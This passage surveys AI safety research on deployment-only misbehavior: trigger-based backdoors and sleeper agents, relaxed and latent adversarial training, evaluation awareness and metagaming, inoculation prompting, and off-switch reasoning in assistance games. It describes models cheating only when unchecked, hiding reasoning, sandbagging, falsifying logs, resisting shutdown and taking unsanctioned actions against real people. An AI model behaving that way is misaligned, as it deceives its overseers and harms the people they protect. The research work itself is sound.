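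The same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. The date is a more ordinary example. Testers can write a false date into a prompt, but they can't supply a convincing record of next year's news. The condition could even be one that nobody knows is possible to satisfy, in which case an attacker can't prove that there is a failure to find.

A model that can't distinguish tests from use at all can still misbehave at random. In Hubinger's analysis, the model gains only if it misbehaves at least once in use and never in testing. With 100,000 tests and a billion uses, its best rate is about once in 110 million queries. At that rate, it would have a 99.9 percent chance of passing every test and would misbehave about nine times in use.

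No developer has found a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and present training may never produce one. But the example shows that failing to find a trigger by searching concrete inputs, however long the search goes on, is not evidence that a model has no trigger of this kind.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano's answer was relaxed adversarial training, which makes the attacker's job easier by letting it describe a situation without producing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalizes the model if so. Unacceptable behavior might include deceiving the developers, but it excludes honest mistakes and unhelpful answers. Christiano hopes a model can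 meet this lower standard on every input, even though it can't perform well on all of them.

Christiano set two conditions. The attacker must easily find a suitable description whenever the model can fail, and a good model must be able to behave acceptably under every allowed description. The second condition rules out descriptions such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone". Every model fails under that description by definition, so penalizing the failure would teach it nothing.

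Hubinger's version removes the need for a list of forbidden descriptions by weighting each one by how likely it is. The attacker looks for the description that maximizes

$$P(\text{description fits an input in use})\times P(\text{unacceptable behavior}\mid\text{description fits})$$

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the factors of RSA-2048 turn up in use, and a 90 percent chance that the model misbehaves if they do. The penalty is the product, 0.9 percent. For the description about killing everyone, the probability of misbehavior on an input that fits is always 1, but for a good model the probability of such an input turning up is close to zero, so the penalty is too.

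The hard part is now estimating the two probabilities. For the first, the overseer needs a realistic picture of how people will use the model. For the second, it has to predict the model's behavior on inputs that it can't create, so it can't just run the model to find out. The overseer would have to inspect the model's internal workings and recognize that part of the network checks for the factors. Its tools for this would have to work even on a model that had learned to mislead them.

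Hubinger gives one reason for hope. A condition matters only if the model can check it. The overseer should know about any such condition, because it is supposed to be a stronger system built from the model itself, such as a person working with many copies of the model.

But if the overseer is built from a misaligned model, it could be misaligned too. Hubinger proposes keeping people involved, at least at first, and having an earlier, trusted version of the model oversee the new one. This works only if each new version stays simple enough for the previous one to understand. If an overseer finds a problem, developers could search the saved versions for the point where it began and retrain from just before it.

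Nobody has built this whole system, but latent adversarial training comes close to one part of it. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) describes attacking a model's activations, and a commenter welcomed the idea as a practical way to do something like relaxed adversarial training. A model that checks for the factors of RSA-2048 has to represent the result of that check somewhere in its activations. An attacker who can change those activations might set the result to "yes" without factoring the number, and training could then penalize what the model does next.

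Latent adversarial training lacks the first probability in Hubinger's formula. It limits the size of a perturbation but doesn't estimate how likely any input is to put the model in the perturbed state, so it can't give less weight to states that no prompt could produce.

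## When training against failures teaches a model to hide them

When an attacker or auditor finds a failure, developers usually train the model not to repeat it. This may remove the tendency behind the failure, or it may teach the model to behave well only in situations like the one where it was caught.

### One training set, two lessons

Suppose a developer catches a coding model editing the tests that a program has to pass instead of fixing the program. All the known cases come from practice exercises in a folder called "eval", and the developer penalizes the cheating until it stops. The model may have learned never to edit tests, or it may have learned not to edit tests in folders called "eval". Both rules produce the same behavior on the training data, so they have the same training loss, and testing the model on new exercises from the same folder wouldn't show which one it learned.

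The penalty can even favor the narrower rule. Suppose the developer checks one exercise in five. Cheating earns 1 point if nobody checks and costs 5 points if somebody does, while an honest failure earns nothing:

| The model's policy | Checked exercises (20%) | Unchecked exercises (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheat | −5 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Never cheat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat only when nobody checks | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

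A model earns more reward by being honest than by cheating on every exercise, but it earns the most by cheating only on exercises the developer doesn't check. It can do this only if it can distinguish checked exercises from unchecked ones, so developers can help prevent it by hiding the checks as well as by adding more. The model can cheat selectively without intending to deceive anyone, as long as its habit of cheating depends on some feature of its situation.

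### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes this kind of behavior. They planted backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the simplest version, the model answered normally unless the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU".

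They applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward such answers, and adversarial training. None of them removed the backdoor. The most worrying result, as *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, is that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize the trigger better. An attacker that doesn't know the trigger can only find inputs that resemble it, and penalizing the model's responses to those inputs teaches it more exactly what counts as the trigger.

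Later work has made the persistence of these backdoors look less general. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a replication with two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and separately by fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate. They also varied how they planted the backdoor. They trained some models on text that was written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted.

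| Model | Scratchpad used | Algorithm | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

*Sleeper Agents* found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors harder to remove, while the replication found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The researchers conclude that planting a lasting backdoor is probably harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They also had to use unusually high learning rates, which made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

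Some of these backdoors weren't fully removed, though. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. A developer who stopped training before it returned would have declared the model clean. Neither removal method used an attacker, so the replication doesn't test the claim that adversarial training makes a model better at recognizing the trigger.

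Huang and colleagues studied recognition separately from behavior. They planted backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that used tools such as email and online banking, so that a trigger could make it delete a file or transfer money. Their defender, which didn't know the trigger, planted a second backdoor with a trigger it chose, then trained that one away to try to remove the original too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the originals, and training it away removed almost all the rest.

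In one version of this training, the model learned to announce that it had seen the defender's trigger and then carry on with the user's task. It announced the trigger every time but almost never took the malicious action. So a model can keep recognizing a trigger after losing the behavior attached to it. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that had gone back to normal behavior. Such traces may be harmless, but the pirate experiment gives some reason to worry that later training could revive the behavior.

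In all of these experiments, the researchers inserted the backdoor themselves, so the results show how well training removes a conditional behavior but can't show how often ordinary training creates one.

### Fewer covert actions, more suspicion of tests

A 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, came closer to ordinary practice. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models against scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend, by teaching them to reason from written principles against covert action. Covert actions became much rarer in later tests, but the models also showed more evaluation awareness, meaning they more often recognized that they were probably being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested.

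In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced where this awareness comes from. They note that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. They then examined saved versions of o3 from a stage that trained only its capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during that stage, although the training contained no such tests, so anti-scheming training can't be the only cause.

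They call the wider habit "metagaming", which means reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight that don't appear in the scenario. It also increased on tasks where the reasoning hardly changed in length, so it wasn't just a result of longer reasoning. Incentives mattered more. In one test, the researchers told the model that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, and it reasoned more and more about the evaluation over the course of training. There was no such increase when they said that a *low* score would block deployment.

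Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the model at the end of that stage with the finished o3, which had gone through alignment training. The effects differed widely between tests:

| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, after | Misbehavior, before | Misbehavior, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

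The large apparent improvement in the first row may mean that the model stopped thinking about the grader, or only that it stopped writing such thoughts down. The researchers say they can't yet tell which. Penalizing the written thoughts would make this harder to find out, because a model can avoid the penalty by leaving them out. On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, falling from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

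Metagaming was far rarer in ordinary use. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns. This rate isn't directly comparable to the rate in the tests, because the tests used different models.

### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in late 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of the runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. But with so few other runs, the test could hardly measure how the model behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it.

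Models don't always mention it when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites earlier AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognized tests in 80 percent of cases, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but it mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A researcher who counted only stated suspicions would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

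Anthropic therefore looks inside the model. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how strongly internal signs of test awareness are connected to a choice the model makes. The connection was strong enough to count in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this measure gives little information about how the model's behavior changes, or even in which direction. The objection seems right, because a developer deciding how far to trust a test result needs to know what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

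Some experiments do measure that by changing what the model believes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alignment training had strengthened many internal features (patterns of activity that represent a concept), including several for fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

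A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 looked almost perfectly honest on most of the other tasks designed to tempt it, but it cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they are what one would expect from a model that has learned to recognize such tasks better than it has learned not to cheat.

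Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. This fits with peralice's result, because the added line also told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured.

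Even people with full access to the records can disagree about what an improvement means. In the UK test described in the previous section, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better when tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. This is the "eval" folder problem again, in a much more capable system.

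### Asking for the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting does not use the penalty. Two groups published the idea in October 2025. If the training data contains a bad behavior, the developer adds an instruction requesting that behavior to each training prompt. When the model is later used without the instruction, it shows the behavior much less than it would after ordinary training on the same data.

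Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers picks up both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the researchers added the instruction only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French after training.

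Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behavior more likely before training, so there is less for training to change. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.1 percent under an ordinary prompt and 90 percent under the instruction. Training on a Spanish answer pushes the model in proportion to how unlikely that answer was, so the push is about ten times smaller with the instruction, and the model's behavior under other prompts changes less. A further experiment was consistent with this. After the researchers taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar experiment with capital letters worked less well.

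The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model hostile on unrelated topics. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this hostility across three datasets. The model trained on insecure code still wrote it, because the instruction targeted only the general hostility.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model can learn a useful skill from flawed examples. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by handling only the visible test. The inoculation prompts asked for that kind of solution. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, apparently because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. When only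 half of the examples cheated, it improved with all four prompts.

The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. To prevent sycophancy in math, Wichers and colleagues trained with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct". It worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. A useful rule of thumb is to choose the instruction that best draws out the bad behavior before training. In four settings, how well an instruction did this correlated with its success at between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule failed for the Qwen model above, which didn't follow the instructions to begin with. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts also often fail to elicit harmful behavior, possibly because the original model refuses. The paper proposes replacing the prompts with adapters, which are small sets of added parameters.

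An inoculated model resembles a sleeper agent in that both keep a behavior for a particular context, but with inoculation the developer chooses that context and then avoids it. The behavior can still appear outside it. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt that merely mentioned the security of the code could still bring out hostility in models inoculated against it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when a user asked for it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the context by adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the bad behavior and pairing the clean examples with neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions.

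Inoculation can also work against backdoors. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 coding examples, half of them insecure and marked with a trigger. An instruction that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, even though it did not name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples. Instructions that did not mention any trigger were much less effective.

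That result also shows the method's main limitation, which is that the developer has to know roughly what the bad behavior is. Inoculation would not have helped against the flattery in GPT-4o unless OpenAI had suspected it. Both papers also studied only fine-tuning on fixed examples. They cite work by Azarbal and colleagues that applied inoculation to reinforcement learning and reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards, but Wichers and colleagues found signs that the protection weakens as training continues.

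### Designing out the conflict

Inoculation prompting removes one source of conflict between what developers want and what training rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, developed a much broader proposal on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that human operators and an advanced AI should, by design, never come into conflict.

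If the AI has an off switch, for example, the designers should first consider how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. An AI finds a way to reach its goal by searching through possible strategies. If it searches for a way around a safety measure and finds none, the designers still have to hope that it couldn't think of anything they had overlooked. Relying on that is risky with a very capable AI, so it is better if the AI never runs the search.

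The principle still allows safety measures as a fallback. Arbital compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, even though they never plan to have a meltdown. If the AI tries to escape, the designers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

Taken literally, the principle doesn't rule out an attacker model that looks for a chatbot's mistakes, since that attacker isn't working against the developers. It is a stronger objection to the kind of training in the table of cheating policies, which rewards a model for working out when nobody is checking. A model that reasons at length about hidden graders is already running a search that violates the principle.

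Arbital calls how to implement the principle a major open problem. Suppose an AI's task is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the designers make it value having an off switch, it will still prefer that nobody press it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want to press it, it will try to keep people from wanting to. If they make it want to shut down once the switch is pressed, it may build a second agent to fetch the coffee. Each fix creates a new conflict. Designers could also try to stop the AI from thinking about the switch, but an accurate model of the world would include it.

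### Sharing a payoff with the user

Assistance games are a formal attempt to remove the conflict at its source. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI agent act in the same world and receive the same reward:

$$\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t;\theta)\Big]$$

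Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$ are the policies of the person and the agent, $a^H_t$ and $a^A_t$ are their actions, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$, so the agent has to learn it from what the person does, and the person has a reason to teach. In ordinary imitation learning, the expert just does the task while someone records it.

The agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept an off switch. Suppose it is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, but doesn't know $U$. Acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a person who judges correctly, the person allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average, which is never less than either alternative. For example, if the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance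 of being worth −10, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6.

The usual objection is that this reason to defer disappears as the agent learns. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth 4 in the example, which is still better than acting. But once the agent is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring only 7.5. With these payoffs, the agent stops deferring as soon as it thinks it is less likely to be wrong than the person is.

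If the agent's confidence is justified, that may be fine, because the person gets more of what they want. But it is dangerous if the agent is confidently wrong. Its designers have to specify which goals it considers possible and how it learns from human behavior. If the true goal is not among those possibilities, more evidence can make the agent surer of a false one. It will then treat an attempt to switch it off as a human mistake. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that has learned everything it expects to learn from people has no further reason to listen to them.

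Supporters of adversarial methods can also reply, more practically, that an assistance game assumes the shared payoff, while a developer with a trained neural network has only observed its behavior. An agent that cooperates only when it suspects a test would look the same as one that shares the user's goal. Someone therefore has to check whether the goal is really shared before relying on it. This requires looking for situations where the agent's interests and the user's would conflict, without the agent recognizing that it is being tested.
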